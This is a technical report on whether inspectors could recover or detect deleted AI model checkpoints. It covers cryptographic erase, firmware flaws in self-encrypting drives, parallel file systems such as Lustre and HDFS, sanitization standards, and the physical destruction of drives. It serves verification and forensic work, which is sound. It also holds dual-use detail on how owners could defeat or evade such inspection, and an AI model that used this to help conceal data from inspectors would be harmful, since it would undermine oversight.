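Cryptographic erase counts as Purge only if the owner has met certain conditions. Chandramouli and Hibbard set them out in the July 2025 draft of the NIST guidelines:

- The owner encrypted all the data before storing it on the drive. An owner who doesn't know whether this is true should not rely on cryptographic erase.
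- The owner knows where the drive stores the data key and any wrapping keys, and can sanitize those places.
- The owner destroys every copy of the data key, or can destroy the keys that wrap it.
- No copy survives in a backup or in escrow, meaning with someone who holds it for safekeeping, unless the owner is confident about how that person stores and manages it.
- The drive generates its keys from good random numbers and implements a strong cipher correctly. US federal agencies must use encryption modules that have passed a government validation programme.

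According to NIST's notice, the final version lets owners destroy more types of key and clarifies when keys managed outside the drive are acceptable. BitRaser, which sells erasure software, says it requires a strength of at least 128 bits.

An owner who fails to meet one of these conditions may leave inspectors something to find. The draft includes a sample of the statement that manufacturers should publish, written for an imaginary hard drive. The drive's own logs are unencrypted and remain after a cryptographic erase, so they might show inspectors how heavily the site had used it. If the drive detects a defect where it stores a key, it tries to rewrite that area and reports success as long as the rest of the operation works, so the damaged area might still contain the old key.

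### What audits of encrypted drives found

Meijer and van Gastel examined nine models from Crucial, SanDisk and Samsung, which together made roughly 60 percent of the solid-state drives sold between 2014 and 2018. They downloaded the firmware or extracted it from the drives, worked out how each model protected its data key, and tested many of their conclusions by taking control of the drive's processor. They assumed that an attacker had a switched-off drive whose owner refused to give the password. An inspector with a seized drive is in much the same position.

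The researchers rated five models as compromised and a sixth as probably compromised. The two oldest Crucial models checked the password but did not use it to protect the data key, so when the researchers changed the password check in the drive's memory, any password unlocked the data. A later Crucial model did use the password, but when BitLocker set up the drive, the firmware also stored copies of the wrapping key protected only by a string of zeros. Samsung's internal drives tied the data key to the password correctly under Opal, but not in one mode of an older standard.

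These attacks work only while the key is still on the drive, so they could help inspectors with a drive the owner had locked, but not with one whose key was gone. The audit found no problems with the randomness of the drives' keys.

The Samsung 840 EVO had a weakness that could affect erasure. It applied wear levelling to its key records, so the drive sometimes wrote an updated record to a new location and left the old one intact. This happened about once in 20 updates, and the old record lasted about a week under casual office use. Meijer and van Gastel showed that they could recover an unprotected data key from an old record after setting a password.

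If cryptographic erase left old key records behind at the same rate, about 50 drives in a cluster of 1,000 would still contain their old keys. Inspectors might then decrypt 5 percent of a checkpoint spread evenly over the cluster, far more than they need for matching. But the researchers demonstrated the weakness after a password change, not an erase, and a drive may remove old records more thoroughly when it erases a key. Samsung told them that its next model stored the records at a fixed address.

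A block erase may leave physical traces of a key, as of other data. But even if inspectors recovered 80 percent of a 256-bit key's bits correctly, as in Buddhanoy's best tests, they would not know which bits were wrong and would still have to search about 2¹⁸⁵ likely keys.

In response to the audit, Samsung advised updating the firmware on its portable drives, and Seagate said its drives were not affected. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, published both responses. Microsoft responded by releasing a preview version of Windows in which BitLocker, by default, no longer left encryption to the drive.

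*Linux disk encryption and self-encrypting drives* (2026) describes tests of 38 drives that advertise support for Opal version 2. The tests found further firmware faults that affect whether encryption works correctly, including possible reuse of the values that make ciphertext depend on its address. If a drive reuses these values, identical data at two addresses could produce identical ciphertext, and inspectors might be able to spot duplicate checkpoints without decrypting them. The tests also found too little randomness in numbers that drives supply to the computer, but this would make data keys easier to guess only if a drive generated them in the same way.

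Large cloud companies want to depend less on drive firmware. Microsoft, Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm developed an open design called L.O.C.K. to manage the keys in self-encrypting drives. According to CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that publishes it, the drive's firmware never has access to the data key, and no decrypted key remains when the power is off. The aim is to make cloud providers confident enough in cryptographic erase that they no longer need to destroy old drives.

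L.O.C.K. would make keys harder for inspectors to recover, but it might give them better evidence of erasure. CHIPS Alliance says L.O.C.K. supports "attested secure erase", which should mean that the hardware can provide a signed record of the erasure.

### Checking that a key is gone

Wei and colleagues point out that inspectors can't confirm that a key is gone by taking the drive apart. The chips contain the same ciphertext whether or not the drive has destroyed the key. If an agreement required a site to delete a model, the owner could keep a copy of the key and inspectors could not tell. An honest owner who had destroyed the key could not prove it if inspectors demanded the key.

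According to Swanson and Wei, to check properly that a drive's key has been destroyed, examiners would have to identify every memory in the controller that had held the key or anything useful for calculating it. They would also need manufacturing details to judge how long those memories retain traces, and then they would have to review the whole design. Swanson and Wei considered it infeasible to repeat this for every drive model, with well over 100 manufacturers on the market.

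A proposed procedure called SAFE (Scramble and Finally Erase) makes it easier to check that a drive has been erased. The drive first destroys its encryption key. It then erases every flash block, overwrites every page with a known pattern and erases the blocks again. In less than a day, examiners can remove the chips and confirm that they are blank.

In 2011, Swanson and Wei expected that destroying the key and then overwriting the drive would take between tens of seconds and a few minutes. On a large modern drive, the overwriting alone would take hours, but the data would be unreadable from the first second if the drive had destroyed the key properly.

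Inspectors who oversaw a deletion could take apart a random sample of drives. If the owner had skipped the block erase on a tenth of them, a sample of 30 would include at least one such drive about 96 percent of the time. Inspecting the drives would not reveal copies of the model that the owner had moved elsewhere.

### Encryption in large data centres

The largest cloud companies seem to encrypt stored data routinely. Microsoft says Azure encrypts data when writing it to storage, and CHIPS Alliance reports that Google and Microsoft have committed to using L.O.C.K. in their storage products. Neither statement is specifically about AI clusters, and a laboratory that runs its own machines may choose differently.

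Operators have little reason to leave encryption off for speed, because self-encrypting drives encrypt all the time and ordinary processors have built-in instructions for AES. Inspectors should therefore expect encrypted drives at a large site and ask early who controls the keys.

### What inspectors could still do

If the machines are still running when inspectors arrive, the keys may be in memory. AES software expands each key into a longer sequence by a fixed formula, so a program can search a copy of the computer's memory for bytes that fit the formula. A self-encrypting drive typically keeps its key in the controller's memory instead. Meijer and van Gastel note that many drives have a debugging port through which someone could extract the key. They also cite a demonstration of hot-plugging, in which an attacker connects an unlocked drive to another computer without cutting its power.

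Cutting the power to a drive preserves its stale pages but erases any keys held in memory, so inspectors should usually try to secure an encrypted drive's key first.

Key servers and their backups are the next places to look. Servers that restart without anyone typing a password must get their keys from somewhere, and an owner who kept only one copy would risk losing everything. The keys to 10,000 drives take up 320 KB, so a copy could easily be on an administrator's laptop. However, a saved password or wrapping key helps only if the drive still holds the wrapped data key, which it may have destroyed.

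An agreement could require owners to disclose their keys on request or to place copies in escrow beforehand. Escrow is easier when the keys come from outside the drive, since many self-encrypting drives never export their keys. Inspectors would need to test the keys periodically on randomly chosen data, because an owner can switch to a new key in seconds. The agreement would also need a rule for cases where an owner claims to have destroyed a key, perhaps treating the loss as a breach of a duty to preserve data.

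Inspectors can also keep the ciphertext in case a key turns up years later, for example from a former employee or a forgotten backup. They should keep the original drives, unpowered, because a drive that has erased its key may no longer return the old ciphertext through its normal interface. Some controllers also contain a permanent key, which the drive needs in order to decrypt its other keys.

Even when inspectors have the right key, reading errors do more damage to encrypted data than to unencrypted data. In XTS mode, one wrong bit scrambles a whole 16-byte block during decryption, which destroys eight 16-bit weights. If one bit in 1,000 were wrong, inspectors would lose about 12 percent of the blocks. They would lose practically all the blocks on flash that the drive has erased, where at best about 80 percent of bits can be read correctly.

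Inspectors who have both the key and a copy of the model could avoid this problem by encrypting the copy and comparing the result with the noisy ciphertext. They would need to know each page's original address. Their copy would also have to be the exact version on the drive, because changing one weight changes the entire encrypted block that contains it. For the same reason, a closely related model would be much less likely to produce a false match than it would on an unencrypted drive.

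## Checkpoints spread across parallel file systems

The storage system for a large training run usually cuts each checkpoint into pieces and spreads them over hundreds or thousands of drives. Full recovery requires nearly all of these pieces in the right order, but matching recovered data to a known checkpoint may require only one.

### From the chips to shared storage

Each AI chip holds a share of the model and its optimizer data. To save a checkpoint, the chip copies its share to the host machine's main memory, and the machine then writes it to storage. *From Detection to Recovery* describes a cluster of 60 machines that trained a model of 102 billion parameters and wrote about 1.3 TB at each save, with most machines contributing about 26 GB. The software reserved memory for this copy when training started and reused it for every save. If the job is still running when inspectors arrive,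 the machines may have nearly all of the latest checkpoint in memory, even if somebody has deleted it from shared storage.

Some checkpoints contain less than a full model. The system that Han and colleagues designed saves frequent updates that record only recent changes, so inspectors could not directly compare a remnant of such an update with a known model's weights.

Many teams first write checkpoints to a flash drive inside the machine, and software then copies them to shared storage in the background. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in reinforcement learning, recommends writing locally first because network storage can be slow. At the 50 MB per second it reports, a 152 GB model takes about 50 minutes to transfer. The guide also warns that a folder that appears to be on shared storage may be on the machine's own drive, so engineers can leave a checkpoint there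 without realizing it.

*ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han et al., 2024) reports that ByteDance uses the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS) as its main checkpoint store. New checkpoints go to servers with flash drives. After a set time, the system moves them to hard drives without changing their file paths. Each move should leave a deleted copy on the flash drives until they reuse the space. The paper also reports that Meta used its own distributed file system, Tectonic, when training Llama 3.1.

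Saving and retention policies vary widely. The team behind the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes, according to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), while Lablup's cluster saved one about every 2.2 hours for most of its run. *What Broke & Why* suggests keeping only the last two, but ByteDance keeps all of them to trace a model's history. Lablup's team apparently kept most of its checkpoints, since 523 saves totaled about 680 TB and storage use grew by about 510 TB. Inspectors would have good reason to ask what happened to a missing checkpoint at a site that normally keeps every one, but much less reason at a site that keeps only two.

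Deleted data may also last longer than the two days estimated earlier for a trillion-parameter run that saves every 20 minutes. Lablup's cluster wrote about 14 TB of checkpoints a day and ended with about 1,290 TB free. If the storage system used all its free space before reusing any, new checkpoints would take about three months to overwrite deleted ones. On flash drives, garbage collection could erase the deleted data sooner.

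### How a parallel file system stores a file

Lustre is a parallel file system that many supercomputers use. Lustre Wiki's *Understanding Lustre Internals* describes two main kinds of server. Metadata servers keep information about files, such as their names and the location of their contents. Object storage servers keep the contents on storage targets, each of which may be a group of drives. To read a file, a computer gets the locations of its pieces from a metadata server, then fetches the pieces directly from the object storage servers.

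Lustre stripes a file by cutting it into pieces of a fixed size, such as 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes), and distributing them to the storage targets in turn. With four targets, the first target gets pieces 1, 5, 9 and so on. It stores these together in one object, so data from distant parts of the checkpoint can be side by side on a drive. Coles and colleagues striped files over many targets when they trained Apertus because this improved speed when many machines used the storage at once.

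Storage systems also keep extra data in case drives fail. The simplest method is replication, which stores complete copies of each piece on different servers. HDFS keeps three copies by default. DeepSeek's file system, 3FS, keeps two, according to Lockwood's summary of the company's description of its cluster.

Erasure coding takes up less space. The system calculates spare pieces from a group of data pieces and uses them to rebuild any that are missing. In the simplest version, it XORs data pieces A, B and C to produce a spare piece P. If B is lost, XORing A, C and P restores it. More complex codes can replace several missing pieces. With eight data pieces and two spares, any eight of the ten are enough to rebuild the whole group, and the system needs only 25 percent more space. BeeGFS, another parallel file system, gets similar protection from the drives beneath it. Futurum Group, a research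 firm, says BeeGFS storage targets are typically RAID 6 or RAID-Z2 volumes, which can survive the loss of any two drives in a group.

### What a delete command removes

When someone deletes a file in Lustre, its name disappears from every machine at once, and the storage servers destroy the objects that hold its contents and free the space. Lustre Wiki's *Trash Can/Undelete HLD*, a design for an undelete feature, describes a file as unrecoverable after this step.

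That is true for someone using Lustre's own commands, but each storage target frees space much as an ordinary computer does when it deletes a file, so the contents can stay on the drives for a time. Inspectors who read the drives directly might still find the pieces, but without the metadata they would not know which pieces belonged together or in what order.

Destroying only the metadata servers would leave the checkpoint contents in place. In the mailing list thread *Data recovery with lost MDT data* (Vicker, 2023), a NASA contractor asked for help after losing a Lustre metadata target. The Lustre developer Andreas Dilger replied that the data was still in the objects and that a repair tool could collect the orphaned objects in a recovery folder.

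HDFS works in a similar way. A central server keeps the file names, and storage servers keep the contents in blocks of typically 64 or 128 MB. Leimich, Harrison and Buchanan explain in *A RAM Triage Methodology for Hadoop HDFS Forensics* that each storage server treats a block as an ordinary file on its local drive. After HDFS deletes the block, its contents remain in free space until the server overwrites them. 3FS may behave similarly, because its storage servers also use a local file system to manage their flash drives, according to Yang and Li (2025) in *DeepSeek-AI Fire-Flyer File System (3FS)*.

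HDFS also has an optional trash folder that keeps deleted files for a set time. It is off by default, but administrators often turn it on. Users can bypass it with an option in the delete command, and other software uses it only if its developers wrote it to do so. Training software that automatically deletes old checkpoints might therefore never put them in the trash.

### The odds of finding every piece

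A full checkpoint of a model with 400 billion parameters, at 14 bytes per parameter, takes up 5.6 TB, or about 5.34 million pieces of 1 MiB each. If the storage system keeps one copy of each piece, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of loss, the chance that every piece survives is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^5,340,000, or about 0.5 percent.

With two copies of each piece, the system loses a piece only if both copies are gone, and the chance of that is one in a trillion. The chance that the whole checkpoint survives rises to 99.9995 percent. Using eight data pieces with two spares would raise it further.

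But full recovery doesn't require a perfect copy. In the example with one copy, only about five pieces, or one millionth of the checkpoint, would be missing on average, and the model would probably still run. After deletion, far more pieces are likely to be gone. The table shows how much of the checkpoint would then be missing, assuming that losses are independent and that inspectors know where every surviving piece belongs.

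| Chance of losing each stored piece | One copy | Two copies | Three copies | Eight data pieces and two spares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.003% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 49% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Erasure coding works well when few pieces are missing but barely helps once half are gone, because most groups no longer have the eight pieces needed for recovery. Extra copies remain useful after heavier losses. If half of all stored pieces survived on a system with three copies, inspectors could recover seven eighths of the checkpoint.

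In practice, losses would not be fully independent. If staff overwrite a file before deleting it, the file system normally writes the new data to every copy. After an ordinary deletion, the copies are more likely to disappear at different times, because each server reuses its free space separately.

The same calculation favours the inspectors when the goal is matching. If each of the 5.3 million pieces has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is about 99.5 percent. Only about 43 percent of the checkpoint consists of weights, and the rest is the optimizer's running averages, but the chance that at least one piece containing weights survives is still about 90 percent. A 1 MiB piece holds 524,288 weights in 16-bit format, 64 times as many as the 16 KB page that was already more than enough for a match.

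Some erasure codes change the data pieces as well as adding spares, so inspectors could not compare a surviving piece directly with the known model. If they knew the system's settings, they could encode their copy of the model the same way and compare the results. Encryption would prevent this unless they also had the key.

### What forensic tests have recovered

Researchers have tested several distributed file systems, but mostly on clusters of a few machines. In *Forensic implications of stacked file systems*, Hilgert, Lambertz and Baier (2024) set up MooseFS with three storage servers, which split files larger than 64 MiB into chunks and kept each chunk on two servers. When they deleted a file, its chunks stayed intact on the drives for 24 hours by default. Even with this delay set to zero, the chunks lasted a couple of minutes.

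Recovering deleted chunks depends on each server's local file system. Every MooseFS chunk starts with a recognizable header, so investigators could search free space for it. They could also use the header's checksums, one for each 64 KiB of data, to find which parts were undamaged. But nothing in a chunk identifies the file it came from, so Hilgert and colleagues needed the central server's metadata to reassemble large files efficiently.

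The researchers also tested GlusterFS, which has no central metadata server. By default, it deleted the stored files immediately. To read its erasure-coded files, they had to build a new system with identical settings and copy the data to it in the original drive order. If they got the order wrong, the reconstruction failed. Inspectors who remove drives from a cluster should therefore record each drive's position.

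Leimich and colleagues describe one earlier test, carried out by Spyridopoulos and Katos in 2011. The pair deleted one of two small files stored in the CloudStore system, then used a central server's logs to work out where both had been stored. They reconstructed both files, but all four storage servers were running on a single physical machine.

*Forensic Examination of Ceph* (Bausch, 2023), a set of slides, presents Vampyr, a tool that reads drives from the Ceph storage system without Ceph's own software. Vampyr can rebuild parts of files from one drive, combine pieces from several drives and recover file and folder names. Ceph makes this easier by including a file number and a piece number in the name of each stored object. Vampyr can also extract a drive's unused areas and show which of them are really empty. The slides do not give a recovery rate for deleted files. A journal article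 with the same title (Bausch and Dewald, 2023) analyses the same storage format.

Other studies recovered a record of the deletion but not the contents. Harshany, Benton and colleagues (2020), in *Big Data Forensics*, added and deleted files on a small HDFS cluster. HDFS numbers its data blocks and the operations on them consecutively, so gaps in the numbers showed that deleted blocks had once existed. The central server's audit logs also showed which storage servers had held them. Inspectors could use such logs to choose which drives to examine, provided the owner hadn't deleted the logs too.

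The team then automated the analysis in *DFS3* (2020). Using one metadata file from the central server, the tool correctly identified all 147 modified blocks among 1,069. A copy of the file made 70 days later still contained signs of the earliest deletions, and the researchers expect those signs to remain indefinitely.

Gaps in the block numbers could give inspectors an idea of a deleted model's size. In blocks of 128 MB, a 5.6 TB checkpoint takes up about 42,000 block numbers. Regular gaps of that length would suggest that the cluster had saved and deleted a series of checkpoints. The estimate would be rough because other files would use some of the numbers in between, and it would not show what the deleted blocks had contained.

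Imaging only the storage drives can miss file system metadata. Martini and Choo (2014), in *Distributed filesystem forensics*, found that it would miss much of the metadata in XtreemFS, which stores metadata on a separate server.

These studies show that inspectors can reassemble files when the metadata survives, and that deleted blocks can remain on the drives for a time. None of them measured how much of a deleted checkpoint survives on a busy cluster, and none tested Lustre or BeeGFS.

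### Copies the owner may forget

Staff often copy checkpoints to other machines. Over six months, Wan and colleagues counted 19,844 cases in which ByteDance's platform rearranged a checkpoint to run on the machines that evaluate models, and another 13,080 in which a checkpoint moved to a new stage of training. Under ByteDance's earlier practice, a separate job downloaded the checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded the result as a new one. An owner who deleted only the original files would miss these versions, as well as any copies of the weights on machines that serve the model to users.

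Machines that are still switched on may have copies of checkpoints in memory. When training restarted on Lablup's cluster, each machine loaded about 200 GB of checkpoint and training data into a cache in main memory. Some of the cached data came from previous sessions.

Storage systems also copy data automatically. Hilgert and colleagues saw MooseFS move chunks between servers after a file changed or the system had been idle. Each move leaves a deleted copy on the old server and resets the chunk's timestamps, so a recent timestamp doesn't show that the data is new.

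A snapshot records the state of a file system at one moment. If staff delete a checkpoint captured in a snapshot, the checkpoint's contents remain on the drives until someone deletes the snapshot too. Backup tapes are another risk for the owner, because deleting a file from the cluster does not erase copies on tape.

Copies on failed drives may be the easiest to forget. When a drive fails, the storage system rebuilds its contents on another drive, and later commands to delete or overwrite files no longer reach the failed one. It may sit for weeks before staff destroy it or return it to the manufacturer. If a system like 3FS spread two copies of a 5.6 TB checkpoint evenly over its 2,880 drives, each drive would hold about 3.9 GB. One failed drive could provide more than enough data for a match, if a laboratory could still read it.

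### Copying thousands of drives

Investigators normally copy a drive in full before examining it, but this is very slow on a large cluster. Leimich and colleagues cite a 2012 estimate that copying one petabyte would take 28 days, or 56 days if investigators also made a working copy. The drives in DeepSeek's system have a total capacity of about 44 petabytes. At the 2012 rate, copying them once would take about 3.4 years.

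Modern equipment is much faster, especially if every storage server reads its drives at the same time. A 15.36 TB flash drive can be read in full in about 85 minutes at 3 gigabytes a second. But the inspectors would also need somewhere to put the data. A 44-petabyte copy would fill nearly 1,500 hard drives of 30 TB each and take about five days to move over a network at 100 gigabytes a second. ByteDance's storage is larger still, at hundreds of petabytes.

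Instead of copying the data, inspectors could run a program on each server that searches for byte patterns typical of model weights, or for pieces of a known model, and sends back only the results. This would need little network capacity, but inspectors would have to trust the servers, perhaps after booting them from the inspectors' own software. The search would also miss stale flash pages that the drives no longer make available.

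Examiners can also take a random sample of drives to a laboratory. If 5 percent of the 2,880 drives still held readable pieces, a sample of 60 would include at least one such drive about 95 percent of the time. Full recovery would still require nearly all the drives.

Leimich and colleagues suggest taking HDFS storage servers offline one at a time so that the cluster can keep working from its other copies. This suits a company that has suffered a data breach, but it could destroy deleted checkpoints. When a server goes offline, the storage system may write new copies of its data to free space on other drives, overwriting deleted data there. Inspectors should therefore stop all writing to the storage system before they remove anything.

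Examiners should also copy the central server's memory before shutting it down. In HDFS, the list of which server holds each block exists only in memory. After a restart, the storage servers can report their remaining blocks again, but not the ones that HDFS has deleted.

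## Sanitization guidance and physically destroyed drives

An owner who doesn't trust erase commands can destroy the drives instead. Researchers have published very few tests of what a laboratory can read from the remains, so much of the evidence comes from official sanitization guidance. Its writers have to judge which methods would defeat a capable laboratory, and some of them may know of unpublished work.

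### How far to trust the guidance

Guidance writers have good reason to be cautious, because secrets may leak if they approve a method that fails. When they advise against shredding, they can't rule out recovery from the pieces, but this doesn't mean anyone has done it. Their approval is stronger evidence, because the US National Security Agency (NSA) presumably knows of no practical way to defeat a method it accepts for drives that held classified data.

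Much of the public commentary comes from vendors such as Blancco, which sells erasure software, and SEM, which sells machines that grind up drives. Their commentary is most useful where it quotes the official texts.

### What NIST changed in 2025

NIST first published its sanitization guidelines in 2006, according to Connolly's article for Blancco, *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*. It revised them in December 2014, released a draft of the second revision in July 2025 and published the final version on 26 September, four weeks after the comment period closed.

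The 2014 edition had appendices with instructions for each type of device. In the new one, Chandramouli and Hibbard concentrate on how an organization should run a sanitization programme. Cryptographic erase is the only technique they still cover in detail. For other techniques, they refer owners to the IEEE 2883 standard, NSA specifications or another standard that the owner's organization has approved. The last option allows many different methods, so inspectors can't tell from a company's statement that it "followed NIST" what its staff did to the drives.

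IEEE 2883, published in 2022, is stricter. Suhler (2023), in *The IEEE Security in Storage Working Group*, explains that some earlier standards had no mandatory requirements, so claims of compliance were meaningless. The new standard has the same three methods as NIST's guidelines, but calls the last one Destruct.

In the July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard advise owners to stop overwriting hard drives many times. Past practice ranged from one pass to 39, and they judge that repeated passes add very little protection. They recommend Purge or Destroy for owners who need more certainty. According to Connolly, the final text says that multiple passes are unnecessary for Clear on some media. This is consistent with the 2008 experiment on hard drives, in which almost nothing could be recovered after a single pass.

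The draft also covers partial sanitization, erasing some of a drive's data and keeping the rest. Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer to sanitize the whole drive because data may have ended up in bad blocks that the drive has since replaced, and because built-in sanitize commands typically work only on a complete drive. The main exception is a drive that encrypts different parts with different keys.

Without separate keys, an owner who wants to remove one model from a working cluster and keep everything else has to rely on ordinary overwriting, which can miss stale copies on flash. *Storage Sanitization* (Suhler, 2024) describes work on a way to erase one user's share of an NVMe drive while other users continue to read and write theirs. Such a method would make selective deletion easier and leave less for inspectors to find.

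### Verification, validation and certificates

The 2025 guidelines distinguish verification, which checks whether an operation finished properly, from validation, which is the decision about whether the data is gone. If staff put a flash drive through a degausser and the machine runs normally, the operation passes verification but should fail validation, because the data is probably still there.

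The draft lets staff verify an erase command by checking the tool's completion status, any errors and the drive's health. Chandramouli and Hibbard consider it unnecessary to read back a sample of the contents unless the organization requires it. Skipping the sample saves time for a company that retires thousands of drives, but it relies heavily on each drive's own report, which was false for one of the drives that Wei and colleagues tested. Inspectors who read back a site's "erased" drives may therefore find data that the owner's staff never looked for.

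Suhler notes that when a computer uses the NVMe feature for reading flash after an erase, the drive may return different data each time the computer reads the same place. This is meant to keep repeated reads from revealing the manufacturer's reliability figures. Inspectors could still use the feature to look for pages that the drive missed, but probably not to measure faint traces in erased cells.

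NIST's certificate has entries for who checked the result and where the drive went next. The owner can also record where backups are. These entries could be the most useful in an inspection because they can lead inspectors to other people and copies. The final edition adds a mention of validation, according to Connolly.

Owners may skip certificates for large numbers of drives that held data of very low confidentiality. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that if the owner doesn't track drives from purchase to disposal, even a complete set of certificates shows only that staff sanitized particular drives, not that they sanitized all of them. The owner also writes the certificates and could falsify them. Chandramouli, Suhler and colleagues (2026) listed what counts as "proof" of sanitization among the open questions in their January webinar, *The Storage Security Shake-Up*.

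### Degaussing

Wei and colleagues explain that degaussing a hard disk disrupts its data, removes the low-level formatting the drive needs to find its tracks, and damages the motor, so the drive will not work again.

A degausser's field must be strong enough to overcome the coating's coercivity, which is its resistance to changes in magnetization. Some newer drives have much higher coercivity. Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) drives, for example, have to warm each spot with a laser before writing to it, but a degausser has to work on the cold disk. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that existing degaussers may be too weak for some new types of drive. NSA's *Policy Manual 9-12* (2026) lists HAMR drives separately from other hard drives, which suggests they need different treatment.

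A degausser that is too weak may break a drive without erasing its disks, so inspectors shouldn't assume that a dead drive is blank. Reading it would still be hard. If the formatting is gone, replacing the motor and heads won't be enough, and examiners would need special equipment to follow the tracks.

The July 2025 draft called degaussing a potential destruction technique, but Connolly quotes the final text as stating that it "does not currently constitute a destroy sanitization technique". Four months later, Chandramouli and colleagues still listed as an open question whether degaussing is Purge or destruction.

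Wei and colleagues tested degaussing directly on seven flash chips, which stored one, two or three bits per cell. They used an NSA-evaluated degausser that could thoroughly sanitize the hard drives of the time. The team didn't expect the field to change the stored charge, but thought it might induce electric currents strong enough to damage the chips' metal layers. The machine applied a rotating field of 14,000 gauss and an alternating field of 8,000 gauss, but all seven chips kept their data.

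Those chips are at least 15 years old, but newer flash also stores data as charge, so there is little reason to expect a different result. Some hard drives contain flash as well as magnetic disks, and Chandramouli and Hibbard advise owners not to rely on degaussing alone to sanitize these drives.

### Bending, drilling and shooting

A drill or a hammer quickly makes a drive unusable but may leave most of the data in place. Rivera and Gupta (2022) warn in *IEEE P2883™ Draft Standard for Sanitizing Storage*, an advisory for the storage industry, that some forms of physical destruction do not guarantee sanitization.

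A 10 mm hole removes about 79 of the 5,000 square millimetres on one side of a hard disk, or 1.6 percent. The other 98 percent still holds its data, but a drive's heads fly nanometres above the disk and would crash into a bent or punctured surface. Examiners would probably need a microscope, which would take centuries to cover one side at the speeds calculated earlier, though they might still read enough for a match.

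Drilling through a flash drive could leave much more readable data. Suppose a 30 TB drive has 15 chip packages, each containing 16 flash dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the cells. Each die stores 1 terabit (125 GB). A hole might ruin one or two packages, but technicians could remove the others and read up to 2 TB from each in the normal way. A hole through the controller might do more harm if the drive encrypts its data, because it could destroy a key stored there.

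NSA's introduction to its list of hard-drive destruction devices, as quoted by SEM, states that machines that only crush or puncture drives "DO NOT SANITIZE" magnetic or solid-state storage on their own. Staff may use them alone only in extreme emergencies and must also use a degausser for routine work on magnetic drives. An owner with an hour's notice of an inspection is in a similar emergency and may have no better tool than a drill.

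### How much data a fragment holds

Shredders tear drives into pieces that may vary in size. A disintegrator has rotating knives that keep cutting until the pieces are small enough to fall through a screen. SEM's *Hard Drives vs. SSDs* quotes the NSA's requirement that a listed solid-state disintegrator reduce any device to pieces with edges no longer than 2 mm. NSA's *Policy Manual 9-12* (2014) gave the same nominal size for hard drives and strongly recommended disintegrating many drives together.

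A flash die that stores 1 terabit on 70 square millimetres holds about 1.8 GB per square millimetre, so a 2 mm square fragment holds about 7 GB. A 30 TB hard drive with ten disks stores 1.5 TB on each side of a disk, or about 300 MB per square millimetre. The table shows how much data square fragments of three sizes would hold at these densities.

| Edge of fragment | Hard disk, one side | Flash, one die |
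|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 7.5 GB | 45 GB |
| 2 mm | 1.2 GB | 7.1 GB |
| 0.1 mm | 3 MB | 18 MB |

A 2 mm square piece of a stacked flash package could hold even more, about 114 GB if 16 layers of silicon stayed together.

These amounts have grown quickly. The largest dies in the 2011 study by Wei and colleagues stored 32 gigabits. On a die of the same area, a 2 mm square would have held about 230 MB, a thirtieth of today's figure.

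A match requires only about 16 KB, so even a 0.1 mm grain could in principle contain hundreds of times as much data as inspectors need. Full recovery is unrealistic, however, because it would require putting the pieces back in order. Cutting ten disks into 2 mm squares produces about 12,500 pieces, and a thousand drives ground up together would produce 12.5 million.

### Whether anyone can read a fragment

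No published experiment appears to have recovered user data from a 2 mm fragment of a modern drive.

Recovering data from fragments of a flash chip is especially difficult. Breaking the die cuts the wires and circuits that select and read its cells, so a chip reader won't work. Examiners would have to measure the charge in individual cells with a microscope, which would be hard even on an undamaged chip because the cells are stacked in more than a hundred layers. The cells of one page also lie in a line across much of the die, so a fragment would contain parts of many pages but few complete ones.

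A piece of a hard disk may be more promising because its data lies on the surface. At 300 MB per square millimetre, 16 KB occupies about 55 square micrometres, which would fit in three of the microscope images described earlier and might take only a few minutes to image. But each bit occupies only about 400 square nanometres, and Kanekal's readings had many errors even on a much less dense drive. Examiners would also have to find the start of a sector and undo the manufacturer's encoding.

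If a laboratory solved these problems, it could probably choose fragments at random. A 2 mm piece holds short stretches of thousands of neighbouring tracks, so it samples a large part of what the drive stored. If a site ground many drives together, a match would show that one of them held the model, but not which one. Inspectors would also need evidence that all the drives in the batch came from the site.

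Experts disagree about whether small pieces are safe. Suhler lists disintegration, incineration and melting as destruction techniques in IEEE 2883, but not shredding or pulverizing. According to Blancco, the standard treats those two as obsolete because newer drives store data more densely. In their draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard still describe both as ways to destroy a drive, but advise owners to use them only for the least sensitive data. Connolly reports that the final text gives the same advice.

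IEEE and NIST take account of how much data a piece contains, while NSA may have based its 2 mm limit on how hard a piece is to read. Mixing pieces from many drives makes whole files harder to recover. But for an owner who wants to hide that a particular model was ever on the site, the amount of data in each piece is the greater risk.

"Disintegration" also has more than one meaning. In NIST's draft, it means reducing a drive to its constituent elements, parts or small particles, for example with acid, until almost nothing is recognizable. SEM uses it to mean cutting a drive into pieces of a set size. An inspector who sees "disintegrated" on a certificate should therefore ask about the particle size.

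### Melting and burning

Melting and complete incineration are more reliable because they destroy the stored pattern. A magnetic coating loses its magnetization when heated above its Curie point, and heat drives charge out of flash cells. An hour at 300°C is equivalent to about 17,000 years of storage at room temperature, according to the formula Buddhanoy used for baked chips. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the range of those experiments, but it suggests that charge should disappear quickly in a furnace.

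However, the heat has to reach the disks or chips. A fire in a server room may burn the plastic and blacken the metal case while the parts inside stay much cooler. Such a fire is unlikely to meet NIST's definition of incineration, which requires reducing the drive to ash.

Few data centres are likely to have a suitable furnace, so an owner would have to send the drives to a contractor. A thousand large hard drives weigh around 700 kg, and moving them would probably produce transport records, invoices and witnesses. The owner could erase the drives first, so inspectors who intercepted the shipment might not find readable data.

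### Recoveries from badly damaged drives

The best-known recovery followed the breakup of the space shuttle Columbia over the United States in February 2003. Searchers found a hard drive from one of its physics experiments in the wreckage. The drive was burnt and partly melted, with dirt inside. Engineers at the recovery company Kroll Ontrack cleaned the disks, put them in a new drive and read about 99 percent of the data. The experiment's scientists published their results in 2008.

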